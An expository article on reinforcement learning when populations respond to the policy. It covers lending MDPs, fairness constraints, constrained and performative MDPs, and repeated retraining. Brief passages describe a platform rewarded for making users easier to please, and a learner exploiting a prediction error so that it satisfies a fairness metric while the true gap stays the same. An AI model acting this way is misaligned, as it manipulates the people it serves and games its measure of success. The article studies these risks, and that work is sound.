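# What standard reinforcement learning can and cannot do when the population responds to the policy

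## What changes when a population responds to the policy?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, where an action now affects what is possible later. A program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in games such as Go, poker and StarCraft, whose rules stay the same however well the program plays. But the decisions of banks, video platforms, tax authorities and chatbot companies change the people they affect. For example, a borrower who defaults finds the next loan harder to get, taxpayers learn what triggers an audit, and viewers come to like what a platform keeps showing them.

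Part of this problem is familiar, because reinforcement learning is designed to handle delayed consequences. The difficulty starts when deploying a policy changes the probabilities from which the program learned that policy.

### A lender as a Markov decision process

A bank decides on loan applications every month. The *state* is what the bank observes before it decides, in the simplest case one applicant's credit score. The *action* is to approve or refuse. The *policy* π is the bank's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "approve everyone above 640", and it may include some randomness. After the action, the bank receives a *reward*, here its profit or loss, and the applicant moves to a new state. The *transition rule* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.

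*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models such a lender with a simple transition rule in which repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default subtracts 150. An applicant at 600 who gets a loan therefore moves to 675 or 450. If 80% of people at that score repay, the average change is 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150 = +30 points.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the *value* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

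V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.99, to take an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today. With γ = 0 the best policy is *myopic*: it takes the profit on this month's loan and ignores what a default does to next year's application. States, actions, transition rule, rewards and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. ("Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. For a lone credit score that is a heavy assumption.)

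The same mathematics also works if the bank tracks the *population state* instead of one person's score. This state could be the share of people at each score or the share of each group that would repay. An action is then the lending rule for a whole month, and the transition rule describes how the distribution of scores changes.

An environment is *stationary* if its transition rule and rewards don't depend on the date or on which policy the bank has deployed. Scores can still rise and fall, and whole neighbourhoods can go from poor credit to good, but the probability of each change, given the state and the action, stays fixed.

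Learning algorithms lean on those fixed odds more than once. The central equation of the field, Bellman's equation, computes the best achievable value of a state from the values of the states that might follow it:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

This works only if the value on the right is still correct when the applicant gets there. A program that isn't given P replaces the sum with an average over observed transitions, and the average approaches the correct value because every sample comes from the same distribution. Stationarity also allows the use of *off-policy data*, meaning data collected while a different policy was deployed. A bank that has lent cautiously for five years can estimate from its records what a bolder policy would earn, as long as the records cover the relevant scores and actions. But if borrowers behave differently under the bolder policy, the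 records don't show that behavior, and collecting more of them under the cautious policy doesn't help.

### Three kinds of change

Populations change for many reasons, and it matters a great deal which reason is at work.

- *Exogenous drift* would happen whatever the policy did. A recession lowers repayment at every score, including among customers of banks that changed nothing. In symbols, P becomes Pₜ, with t for the date.
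- *Change through the state* happens when people move around inside a fixed transition rule. Defaults pull scores down, so the bank meets a weaker pool of applicants next month, but an applicant at 600 still has the same chance of repaying as before.
- *Change in the transition rule* happens when the deployed policy alters the odds themselves. Suppose applicants learn that the bank favours people with few open credit lines, and some of them close accounts in order to qualify. An applicant with few credit lines is now a worse risk than a similar-looking applicant was last year. The state and the action are the same, and the odds have moved. P becomes P_π.

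We can distinguish three kinds of change by holding one state and one action fixed and looking at the probabilities of what happens next. If those probabilities change over time while the policy stays the same, the cause is exogenous drift. If they change when the bank alters what it would do *in other states*, the policy has changed the transition rule. If they stay the same and only the mix of states changes, the change happens through the state.

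Some effects of a policy look like changes in the transition rule but are already part of it. A bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which itself makes default more likely. This is a serious problem for a model that only predicts default, because its forecast helps to bring about the outcome. But in an MDP where the interest rate is the action, P(s′ | s, a) includes the rate's effect on the borrower. Whether a case counts as a change in the transition rule therefore depends partly on what the bank records. Real data can make the cause even harder to identify. If a bank changes its policy in the month a recession begins and repayment falls, the policy and the recession are both possible causes.

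### Where the subject came from

One root lies in research on algorithmic fairness. By 2018 researchers had proposed various constraints to protect disadvantaged groups from automated decisions, and had mostly judged those constraints on a snapshot of the population. Liu and colleagues asked what happens to the protected group one step later. Their bank faces a disadvantaged group A and a second group B, and sets an approval probability for each score in each group. The average change in group A's score is

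Δμ_A = Σₓ p_A(x) τ_A(x) Δ(x)

where p_A(x) is the share of group A at score x, τ_A(x) is the chance of approval at that score, and Δ(x) is the expected score change for someone who gets a loan. People whom the bank refuses keep their score. If the bank approves the best applicants first, the group's average score rises with the approval rate for a while, peaks, and then falls, eventually below where it started, as more and more of the additional borrowers default.

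If a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, a loan helps them on average when their chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment breaks even only at four fifths, so if it maximises profit, it stops lending before it reaches people whom a loan would hurt. *Demographic parity* requires the bank to approve the same fraction of each group, which can make it lend to those people. When group A is small, the most profitable common rate is close to the most profitable rate for group B alone, and at that rate the bank lends to many people in group A who will default.

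Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with black borrowers as 18% of the population and white non-Hispanic borrowers as 82%. At the four-to-one loss ratio, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, but plain profit maximisation and *equal opportunity*, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, did not. At a ten-to-one ratio, demographic parity no longer lowered the average. A bank with that ratio breaks even only when the chance of repayment is about 91%, so it makes so few loans that even approving both groups at the same rate doesn't lower black borrowers' average score.

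The score distributions and repayment rates in this exercise are real, but the 75- and 150-point score changes are modelling choices, the horizon is a single step, and a refusal does the applicant no harm. The results also vary. Equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend *less* to the protected group than profit alone would, and fairness constraints look better if the bank underestimates that group's creditworthiness. The exercise therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the effect of a fairness rule depends on how scores respond to loans, which the rule's static definition leaves out. The bank's policy changes only the state here, because the chance of repayment at a given score never depends on the policy.

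Later work has mostly studied longer horizons and provided stronger guarantees. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a literature that now includes MDPs whose states are income levels and reinforcement learning under fairness constraints. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a classification algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a solution with unfair delayed effects below a level the user chooses.

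Before his work on game theory, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how three scholars later answered that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, if outcomes vary continuously with forecasts. Machine learning researchers continued to assume that the model has no effect on the process that generates the data.

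Supervised learning normally assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution D. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The same θ always produces the same distribution, so the framework excludes drift from other causes. Earlier research on "concept drift" allowed change from any source, and Perdomo and colleagues argue that this generality made it hard even to agree on an objective. In practice, a firm that overlooks its own influence finds that its model has gone stale and retrains it repeatedly. Because the framework limits change to the effects of deployment, it makes it possible to study where this retraining leads.

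*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of this effect from public schools in Wisconsin, where students receive extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. The paper also advances the theory beyond its state in 2020 by showing that a learner reaches a stable outcome on average if it picks at random among the models a suitable online algorithm has produced. This result requires no assumption about how the population responds. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the framework to related problems such as adversarial attacks, where someone slightly alters an input to change a model's output.

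### The performative MDP

Credit decisions, recommendations and tax audits come in long sequences, so the idea needed a version for MDPs. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, supplied it. In place of one MDP there is a family of them, one for each policy the bank might deploy:

M(π) = (P_π, r_π)

The states, actions, starting distribution and discount factor are the same for every policy, but the transition rule P_π and the rewards r_π depend on the policy π. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that conventional reinforcement learning is the special case in which P_π = P and r_π = r for every policy, so that there is only one MDP.

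When a population responds to the policy, the policy both chooses actions and changes the environment in which they are taken. V(π′; π) denotes the value of following policy π′ in the environment that deploying π has produced. Suppose a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Its old policy π ignores open credit lines, and under that policy 90% of borrowers with few lines repay. The bank considers a new policy π′ that approves exactly the applicants with few lines. From its records, it estimates a profit of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per loan. After the bank deploys π′, other applicants close accounts to qualify, and repayment among people with few lines drops to 80%. The profit per loan is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The records gave a good estimate of V(π′; π), but the bank needed V(π′; π′), the value of π′ once applicants have responded to it.

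The value of a policy in the environment it produces is its *performative value*. A performatively optimal policy has the highest performative value. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher value in the environment that the first policy produces. In general, optimal and stable policies are different.

Any change of policy alters how often the bank meets each combination of score and decision, even if the transition rule is fixed. (The discounted frequency of each state and action under a policy is its *occupancy measure*.) Perdomo and colleagues observe that all reinforcement learning is performative in the loose sense that the policy shapes the data. In a performative MDP, the policy also changes the transition rule P and the reward r.

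M(π) is also an idealisation. It assumes that the population responds immediately, fully, and only to the current policy, whereas real borrowers take time to learn what a bank rewards. It also doesn't depend on time, so a recession has to be modelled separately. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) notes extensions in which the environment adjusts gradually. It also points out that most convergence proofs assume a bound on *sensitivity* (how much the environment changes per unit of change in the policy) that is hard to verify, which may be the bigger problem in practice. The bound can fail outright when the population consists of other agents who switch abruptly from one best reply to another.

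### What alignment means here

For populations, a policy is aligned if its long-run effects on people match what was intended. This definition covers two problems, and one is much harder than the other.

In the easier case, somebody can state a goal for the population's outcomes, such as fewer defaults or a higher average credit score in a particular group. The goal is a fixed function of the population state. The learner can fail because the reward represents the goal poorly or because it has the dynamics wrong. Liu and colleagues' bank could have both problems, since its reward is profit and the goal concerns the borrowers' scores. They suggest optimising group A's score directly, with a cap on how much profit the bank gives up. That is sensible if someone has a decent model of how loans change scores, but of little use otherwise.

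The harder problem arises when the policy can change what people want. Suppose a platform's reward is user satisfaction. It can earn that reward by finding videos people like, or by making people easier to please. A reward for changing people in this way is an *influence incentive*. The problem is formally very similar to lending. Liu and colleagues give advertising as a second example, in which a person's interest in a product replaces the credit score and an ad can raise or lower it. An outside observer can still judge a credit score that the bank's policy has changed, but a policy that changes preferences changes what one would normally use to judge it. Predicting people's responses more accurately helps with the stated-goal problem but can make this one worse, because a learner that predicts influence well can also exploit it.

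### The candidate techniques

Six families of technique might be of use to the bank or the platform, and they depend on stationarity in different ways.

- Planning with value functions solves Bellman's equation directly or learns its solution from data. Q-learning, the best-known example, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. It needs the odds to hold still while information about later rewards works its way back to earlier decisions.
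- Policy gradients skip the equation and adjust the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises its value. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, they provably reach a local optimum for many common classes of policy, whereas Q-learning can diverge once it relies on approximation. The standard formula accounts for how the parameters change the bank's actions, and treats P as a constant.
- Constrained learning maximises reward subject to a limit. One example from Gohar and colleagues is return parity, under which the expected long-run rewards of two groups may differ by no more than a set amount.
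- Repeated retraining deploys a policy, collects data from the changed environment, optimises as if that environment were now fixed, and starts again. Many firms do this already, whether or not they think of their own policy as the cause of the change.
- Methods for changing environments give recent data more weight or discard old data, and their guarantees typically require a cap on how many changes occur or how large they are in total. A performative environment is more orderly than that, as Mandal and colleagues stress, because it responds to the policy and does not change arbitrarily.
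- Multi-agent learning gives the applicants, or rival lenders, goals and decisions of their own. Traditional research, the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, normally studies a single agent, so everyone else gets folded into P. Modelling them separately can explain *why* P_π moves, at the price of having to know, or guess, what they are after.

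## When is it enough to treat the population as the state?

In the most favourable case, the bank can observe the whole distribution of its applicants, s, and next month's distribution depends only on s and this month's lending rule a, through a fixed P(s′ | s, a). The standard methods then keep their usual guarantees, however strongly people respond to loans.

This condition also covers cases where applicants change their behavior to qualify. If they close credit lines, for example, an MDP built around a single applicant fails. For a bank that tracks the population, the closed accounts are one effect of this month's rule, and P(s′ | s, a) includes them.

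### A lender with two states

Suppose the population has two possible states, low and high creditworthiness, and each month the bank lends either leniently or strictly.

| State | Lending | Profit | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lenient | 3 | Low |
| Low | Strict | 1 | High |
| High | Lenient | 6 | Low |
| High | Strict | 5 | High |

Lenient lending earns more this month in both states, so a myopic bank always lends leniently. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the low state, always lending leniently is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Always lending strictly earns 1 in the first month and 5 in every later month, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 46. By Bellman's equation, no other policy does better, because lending leniently for one month and strictly afterward is worth less in both states. In the high state, it is worth 6 + 0.9 × 46 = 47.4, compared with 50 for always lending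 strictly. In the low state, it is worth 3 + 0.9 × 46 = 44.4, compared with 46.

At a discount factor of 0.3, always lending leniently is worth 3/0.7 ≈ 4.3 and always lending strictly is worth 1 + 0.3 × 5/0.7 ≈ 3.1, so the myopic choice is better. Below one third, lenient lending is best in both states. Between one third and one half, the bank should lend strictly if it starts in the high state and leniently if it starts in the low state. Above one half, it should always lend strictly. At 0.3, the bank has a correct model of how lending affects people and uses it to keep them in the low state forever, because its reward is profit and it discounts future profit heavily.

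Now suppose the bank records its decisions and profits but can't observe the state. To explore, it lends strictly with probability q each month, whatever happened before. The population is in the high state exactly when last month's lending was strict, so lenient lending earns 3 + 3q on average and strict lending earns 1 + 4q. The difference is 2 − q, which is at least 1. If every month looks the same to the learner, its estimate of the future is the same after either decision, so the discount factor drops out of the comparison and even a very patient learner picks the myopic policy.

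Lenient lending also appears to earn about 3 at a bank that is nearly always lenient, and about 6 at one that is nearly always strict. The reward therefore seems to depend on the deployed policy, although the rules of the environment never changed. In this example the bank can easily fix the problem by recording last month's decision, which reveals the state.

### Putting a limit on unfairness

A lender may have obligations besides profit. A *constrained MDP* adds a second reward g to the usual one, here a measure of fairness, and requires its long-run total to reach some level c:

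maximise V_r(π) subject to V_g(π) ≥ c

With this addition, Bellman's principle may no longer hold, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. The best decision in one state now depends on how much of the allowance the bank uses up in the others. The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose lenient lending earns 3 and causes one unit of disparity, strict lending earns 1 and causes none, and the limit is half a unit per month on average. Always lending leniently breaks the limit, and always lending strictly earns only 1. A bank that chooses between the two by tossing a coin every month meets the limit exactly and earns 2 on average.

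If the transition rule is known and there are only finitely many states, linear programming solves the problem exactly. The trick is to search over occupancy measures λ(s, a) instead of policies, because both rewards are linear in λ:

maximise Σ λ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σₐ λ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) D(s′) + γ Σ λ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every s′

Here D is the starting distribution. The condition keeps the flow of people consistent, since everyone in state s′ either started there or moved there. The fairness limit adds one more linear condition. The policy then chooses action a in state s with probability λ(s, a) / Σₐ λ(s, a).

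Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, applied this to lending, with a single applicant as the state and the population represented by the occupancy measure. Their bank never observes an applicant's true chance of repaying, so it estimates it with two counts. A repayment adds one to the first count and a default adds one to the second. A refusal can also add to the second, because people who can't get a loan may turn to more expensive credit. In simulation, a learner that ignored these effects learned unfair policies. Another learner, which guarded against any possible change in the population, was fair but performed poorly. Wen and colleagues also prove that in some MDPs no policy satisfies demographic parity over time.

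When the bank has to learn as it goes, the usual tool is the *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit into a price ν:

L(π, ν) = V_r(π) + ν (V_g(π) − c)

The learner maximises L over policies, raises ν when the policy breaks the limit, and lowers ν when there is room to spare. In the coin-toss example the right value of ν is 2, at which both kinds of lending are worth 1. Just below 2 the learner lends leniently every month, and just above 2 it lends strictly every month. So ν tends to swing around 2, and the bank alternates between breaking the limit and being stricter than it needs to be. The bank meets the limit on average over time but breaks it during every lenient spell.

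Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods only cover the average violation across episodes, so an unusually fair episode can cancel out a violation in another. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, without this cancellation, total violations over K episodes can be kept to roughly √K growth. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) proves that a primal-dual algorithm, which updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, can also keep total violations growing more slowly than K without cancellation. This matters for borrowers because applicants refused last year gain nothing when the bank is extra generous to different people this year.

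### Learning the response while lending

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the bank doesn't know how people will respond. The state s is the joint distribution of people's features, their group, and whether they are qualified (for example, able to repay). The action a is a classifier, and the policy chooses a classifier for each population state, possibly at random. Each month has a loss L(s, a) and a disparity D(s, a), both between 0 and 1. The learner maximises the sum of 1 − L over H steps while keeping the sum of 1 − D above a threshold.

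This set-up lets us define disparity as a property of the population itself, such as the gap between two groups' qualification rates. A policy that plans ahead can change that gap over time, but a static fairness constraint can't, because no classifier can change the gap that exists today.

Yin and colleagues present an algorithm called L-UCBFair for the case where the transition rule is unknown but does not depend on the date, and the bank observes s. The algorithm repeats four steps in every episode of H months.

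1. It estimates future reward and future fairness, Q_r(s, a) and Q_g(s, a), as weighted sums of d features φ(s, a). Working backwards from the last month, it fits the weights by regression on all earlier episodes. The target is the reward observed in a month plus the estimated value of the state that followed. This is *least-squares value iteration*.
2. It adds a bonus β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) to both estimates, where Λ summarises the features of the data so far. The bonus is large for combinations of population and classifier unlike any the bank has tried, so the algorithm assumes the best about them until it has data.
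3. It picks a classifier. A classifier here is a pair of score thresholds, one per group, and there are infinitely many pairs. The algorithm therefore divides them into M regions, each made up of the points nearest to one centre. It scores every centre by Q_r + νQ_g, draws a region at random with strong preference for high scores, and then draws a classifier uniformly from that region.
4. It raises the price ν if estimated fairness is below the threshold and lowers it otherwise, within fixed limits.

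Because the bonus also applies to fairness, the algorithm will try classifiers that turn out to be unfair, and these will harm real applicants.

The guarantee depends on the *linear MDP* assumption. Transitions and both rewards must be linear in the same d features:

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩, r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_r⟩, g(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_g⟩

If this holds, the value of taking a in s is also linear in φ, whatever the policy does afterwards, because s and a affect later rewards only through P. The regression in step 1 then has the right form, and the learner needs to estimate d weights for each reward and month instead of a value for every possible population.

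With high probability, both the *regret* (the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the constraint) and the total fairness violation grow no faster than H²√(d³K) over K episodes, up to constants and logarithms. The bound on the average per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The total violation allows episodes to cancel out, so if one falls short of the threshold by 10 and the next exceeds it by 10, their total violation is zero.

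The bound also takes a very long time to become informative. Regret is at most H per episode, or HK over K episodes, so the bound is informative only when it is below HK. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires more than H²d³ episodes. The synthetic experiments had H = 100 and used a network with 64 outputs to produce the features, so d = 64 and the threshold is about 2.6 billion episodes. The experiments trained L-UCBFair for 2,000 steps. Loss and disparity both fell during that training, which is encouraging, but the theorem can't explain why.

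The features are also a problem, because Yin and colleagues obtained them by training a neural network on 100,000 samples collected under a random policy. That is possible in a simulator but not at a bank. The network was trained to predict the two rewards from the features, so the rewards are roughly linear in them. It was not trained to predict the transitions, which Yin and colleagues simply assume are linear in the same features.

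### The simulated populations

Because real populations may violate the linear assumption, the paper also tries a deep reinforcement learning method with no guarantees, called R-TD3. It adapts TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and minimises

E Σ [(1 − λ_τ) L + λ_τ D], with λ_τ = τ/H

In an episode of 150 steps, disparity has a weight of 0.1 at step 15, 0.5 at step 75, and 1 at the end, when loss no longer counts. The weight starts low because a strict fairness constraint in every period can push the population towards a bad equilibrium. Unlike the penalty weight in L-UCBFair, it depends only on the step number, not on how much unfairness there is. The schedule also requires an end date, which most lenders don't have.

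The simulated people follow *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory in which individuals copy successful members of their own group. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, W₁ the average payoff of being qualified, and W₋₁ the payoff of not being qualified, then

q′ = q W₁ / (q W₁ + (1 − q) W₋₁)

With q = 0.5, W₁ = 1.2 and W₋₁ = 0.8, the share rises to 0.6. People prefer acceptance to rejection, but qualifying takes effort, so the payoff from qualifying depends on how selective the classifier is. If the bank accepts nearly everyone, people have little reason to qualify. The problem then resembles that of the two-state lender, where generous acceptance earns more now but lowers the quality of the population later.

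One set of experiments used synthetic features. Another used the Adult dataset, an extract of American census records, with sex as the group and an income above $50,000 as the qualification. The features in the second set are real, but people's responses to the classifier are still simulated with the replicator model.

Yin and colleagues compared their two algorithms, L-UCBFair and R-TD3, with two repeatedly retrained baselines. The myopic baseline minimised current loss, and the max-min baseline minimised the current loss of the worse-off group. Each baseline also had a version that penalised current disparity. On the Adult data, all methods ran for 150 steps from the same 16 starting states, and the reward was the share of the population that was both qualified and accepted. The baselines left the two groups with different qualification rates and did worse over the episode. The myopic baseline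 with the fairness penalty increasingly violated demographic parity. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 accepted fewer people at first, but they raised qualification rates in both groups and ended with higher rewards. When the constraint was on the gap in qualification rates, both algorithms closed the gap, and R-TD3 had the lower average loss in the synthetic population.

These results show that a learner can discover the value of investing in a population, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the reward. If a bank is rewarded for accepting qualified people and not penalised for accepting unqualified ones, it maximises this month's reward by accepting everyone, which is about the worst thing it can do to this population. When the reward also gave 0.8 for each correct rejection, R-TD3 showed no clear advantage over the baselines on the Adult data, which the paper reports as a negative result. This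 may be partly because there was less to gain. The bank earns 1 per person when everyone is qualified and accepted, but it still earns 0.8 per person when nobody is qualified and everyone is rejected.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reports a worse version of the same problem. If the bank's loss counts wrong decisions, its performance after deployment can improve because applicants have become less qualified, presumably since people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify. The paper also shows when a bank that gives fairness very little weight would do better by its own measure if it gave fairness more. This holds if the fairness goal is to help the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate, and if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them less costly to the bank than rejecting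 them. On American credit score data, small fairness weights were bad for both sides when rejections cost the bank nothing.

### Estimating the response first

The other approach is to avoid experimenting on people as far as possible. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, first estimate how scores respond to decisions, from past data or expert knowledge, and then compute a single policy that leads to a fair population and keeps it there. For a group g, the chance of moving from score x to score k is

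P_π(k | x, g) = Σ T(k | x, d, y, g) π(d | x, g) ℓ(y | x, g)

where d is the decision, y is whether the person would repay, T is the estimated response, ℓ is the probability of repayment, and the sum runs over d and y. The search is for a policy π whose long-run score distribution meets the fairness target. Two conditions guarantee that the population converges to this distribution from any starting point. It must be possible to get from every score to every other, and people must not move between scores in a fixed cycle.

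In simulations based on American credit scores, with four score bands and two groups, the policy consists of eight probabilities, and a laptop can compute it in under 10 seconds. The goal was high profit while approving people who would repay at nearly equal rates in both groups. Ten random starting populations all converged to the same distribution within 200 steps. A baseline retrained at every step for short-term fairness achieved it by lending to everyone, which lost money. The long-term policy stayed profitable, but for about the first 20 steps it gave the two groups very different chances of getting a loan, and people affected during that period might reasonably object.

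The method is also useful for seeing what a target leads to before anyone deploys it. Rateike and colleagues set the target as the highest share of people able to repay, and assumed that rejected applicants work to improve their scores. The computed policy refused every applicant from the privileged group, because refusals raise scores under this assumption and the target didn't include access to credit.

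This approach is weakest where it estimates how the population responds. In one test, the data came from a biased lender that had approved 90% of white applicants but only 30% of black applicants in the top two score bands. The policy computed from those records still led to a stable population and was quite fair in absolute terms, but it was less fair than policies computed from the true probabilities or from records of random lending. In general, estimation errors remove the guarantee that the population will reach the intended state. Data that follow the same people over time are also scarce, and the response is hard to estimate when scores are continuous.

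So the bank must either know how people respond or find out by experiment. Valdrighi and colleagues say much the same about long-term fairness methods. They object that the dynamics can be very complex and that exploration can be unethical, as when bail is decided by a coin flip.

### Does adding more state always help?

If the transition odds seem to depend on the policy, the state may be missing something, and adding it can restore a fixed transition rule. In the two-state lender example, adding last month's decision to the state solved the problem completely. A bank can also account for recessions by adding the unemployment rate. If applicants react to how often the bank has approved people like them, it can add its approval history.

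Taken literally, the claim is true but doesn't help much. Any changing environment becomes stationary if the state includes the date. But each date occurs only once, so the learner has no repeated observations to average, and it can't use March's data in April without assuming that the two months are similar. Enlarging the state is useful only if the bank can observe the enlarged state and encounters it often enough to learn from it.

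*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that treating the population as the state is often not enough in lending. In the paper's model, each person has a probability of applying for a loan, which falls if the bank keeps rejecting their group. The bank doesn't observe this probability, so adding it to the state makes the problem a *partially observed* MDP, for which standard algorithms aren't designed. A group that stops applying altogether also generates no data, so two policies can produce identical records but affect people's wealth differently. Palit, Das and colleagues argue that fixing this would require putting the policy itself into the state, and that the learning problem would then no longer be well posed.

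The bank can't observe application rates directly, but that doesn't rule out treating the population as the state. The true chance of repayment is also hidden in the model of Wen and colleagues, so they use the bank's estimate of it as the state. A bank could do the same with application rates if it knew how they respond to approvals. In the model of Palit and colleagues, next month's application rate depends on the current rate, the current applicants, and the approval probabilities the bank gives them. If those probabilities count as the action, the rule for updating the rate is fixed, and the policy doesn't have to be part of the state.

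The missing data are a much harder problem, and a better description of the state can't solve it. Suppose a group sends 1,000 applications a month, and the number halves every month because the bank rejects nearly all of them. After ten months, the group sends about one application a month. From then on, the bank can't learn from its records whether a more generous rule would bring people back, and the records would look the same even if its rule had already become generous. The bank can find out only by doing something that reaches the people who left.

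The state must include the policy if people react to what the bank *would* do in cases that haven't come up. For example, people may never apply because they are sure the bank would reject them. The problem is then a performative MDP again, and we can learn nothing about one policy from data on another unless similar policies have similar effects.

Even for people who apply, the bank sees only part of the state. It learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, a problem known as *selective labels*. In the work of Yin and colleagues, the state includes everyone's qualifications, even those of people the bank rejects. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that equal results among accepted applicants do not imply equal results in the population. For example, if the people a bank accepts from each of two groups repay 90% of the time,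 the bank measures no gap, even if 80% of one whole group would repay and only 40% of the other. Measuring equal opportunity among accepted applicants is even less informative, because their approval rate is always 100%.

Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions helps only if the predictions are good. For the gap in qualification rates,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is a group's rejection rate and ε the average amount by which the predictor overestimates its rejected members. Suppose the true gap is 15 points in favour of group 1, the bank rejects 60% of group 0, and the predictor overestimates those people by 20 points while being right about group 1. The measured gap is then 3 points. A learner that minimises the measured gap can exploit this error and leave the true gap as it was. The remedy in the paper is to limit the error term as well as the measured gap,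 and to encourage enough exploration to keep the predictor accurate. In partly simulated environments this came close to a learner with access to all outcomes, although the bank still has to make some loans it would otherwise refuse.

Finally, a larger state is harder to learn. With two groups and four score bands, rounding every share to a multiple of 10% leaves about 80,000 possible populations. With 100 possible scores, there are more than 10²⁷. If the state also includes the bank's lending rules from the past 12 months, with 100 possible rules each month, the number is multiplied by 10²⁴. A learner can avoid listing all these cases by using features like those in L-UCBFair, but only if someone has found features that work. The number of regions in L-UCBFair's action space also grows exponentially with the number of thresholds. With one threshold per group and 100 settings per threshold,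 there are 10,000 regions for two groups and 10 billion for five.

Sometimes the bank can avoid tracking the whole distribution by planning for individuals, as Wen and colleagues do. With 100 scores, two groups and two decisions, their linear program has about 400 variables. This works if people don't affect one another's odds, and if profit and fairness are both averages over individuals. It fails if people copy successful neighbours, or if the bank has a fixed sum to lend, so that lending to one person means refusing another. The bank then has to track the whole distribution, or a summary of it like those used to control large populations.

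## Does repeated retraining settle, and on what?

Under repeated retraining, the bank updates its policy on fresh data, people adjust to the new policy, and the bank has to retrain. This cycle may never end, and a policy that ends it isn't necessarily a good one.

### Stable and optimal policies

As before, V(π′; π) is the value of following policy π′ in the environment that deploying π has produced. Mandal and colleagues use it to define two different goals:

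- π is performatively *stable* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′.
- π is performatively *optimal* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every policy π′.

Retraining picks the policy with the highest V(π′; π) each time, so if it stops changing the policy, that policy is stable.

Mandal and colleagues show how far apart the two goals can be with an example that has one state and two actions, a and b. The policy chooses a with probability θ, and the rewards are

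r(a) = 1/2 − εθ, r(b) = 1/2 + εθ

for a small positive ε. We could picture a platform with two kinds of video, where people tire of a the more they see of it and enjoy b more as a change.

Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more, so retraining switches entirely to b. At θ = 0 both actions pay 1/2, and a learner that keeps its current policy in a tie stays there. This is the only stable policy. The average reward per step under a general θ is

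θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ²

which is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy earns 0.525 and the stable one 0.5. Showing a a quarter of the time makes b more rewarding for the other three quarters. Retraining misses this because it treats the extra reward for b as a fixed feature of the environment, and then drops the action that creates it.

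The optimal policy isn't stable either. At θ = 1/4, the reward is 0.55 for b and 0.45 for a, so the next round of retraining would move away from it. In general, as *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* points out, stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality.

### How the algorithm works

Mandal and colleagues retrain over occupancy measures instead of policies. Proofs that a stable point exists usually need any blend of two best replies to be a best reply as well, and this can fail for policies. It holds for occupancy measures, because the total reward is linear in them. (These papers leave out the factor 1 − γ, so the entries of an occupancy measure d add up to 1/(1 − γ).)

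Each round has three steps.

1. The bank deploys π_t, and the population responds. This produces the rewards r_t and the transition rule P_t.
2. The bank solves

   maximise Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖²

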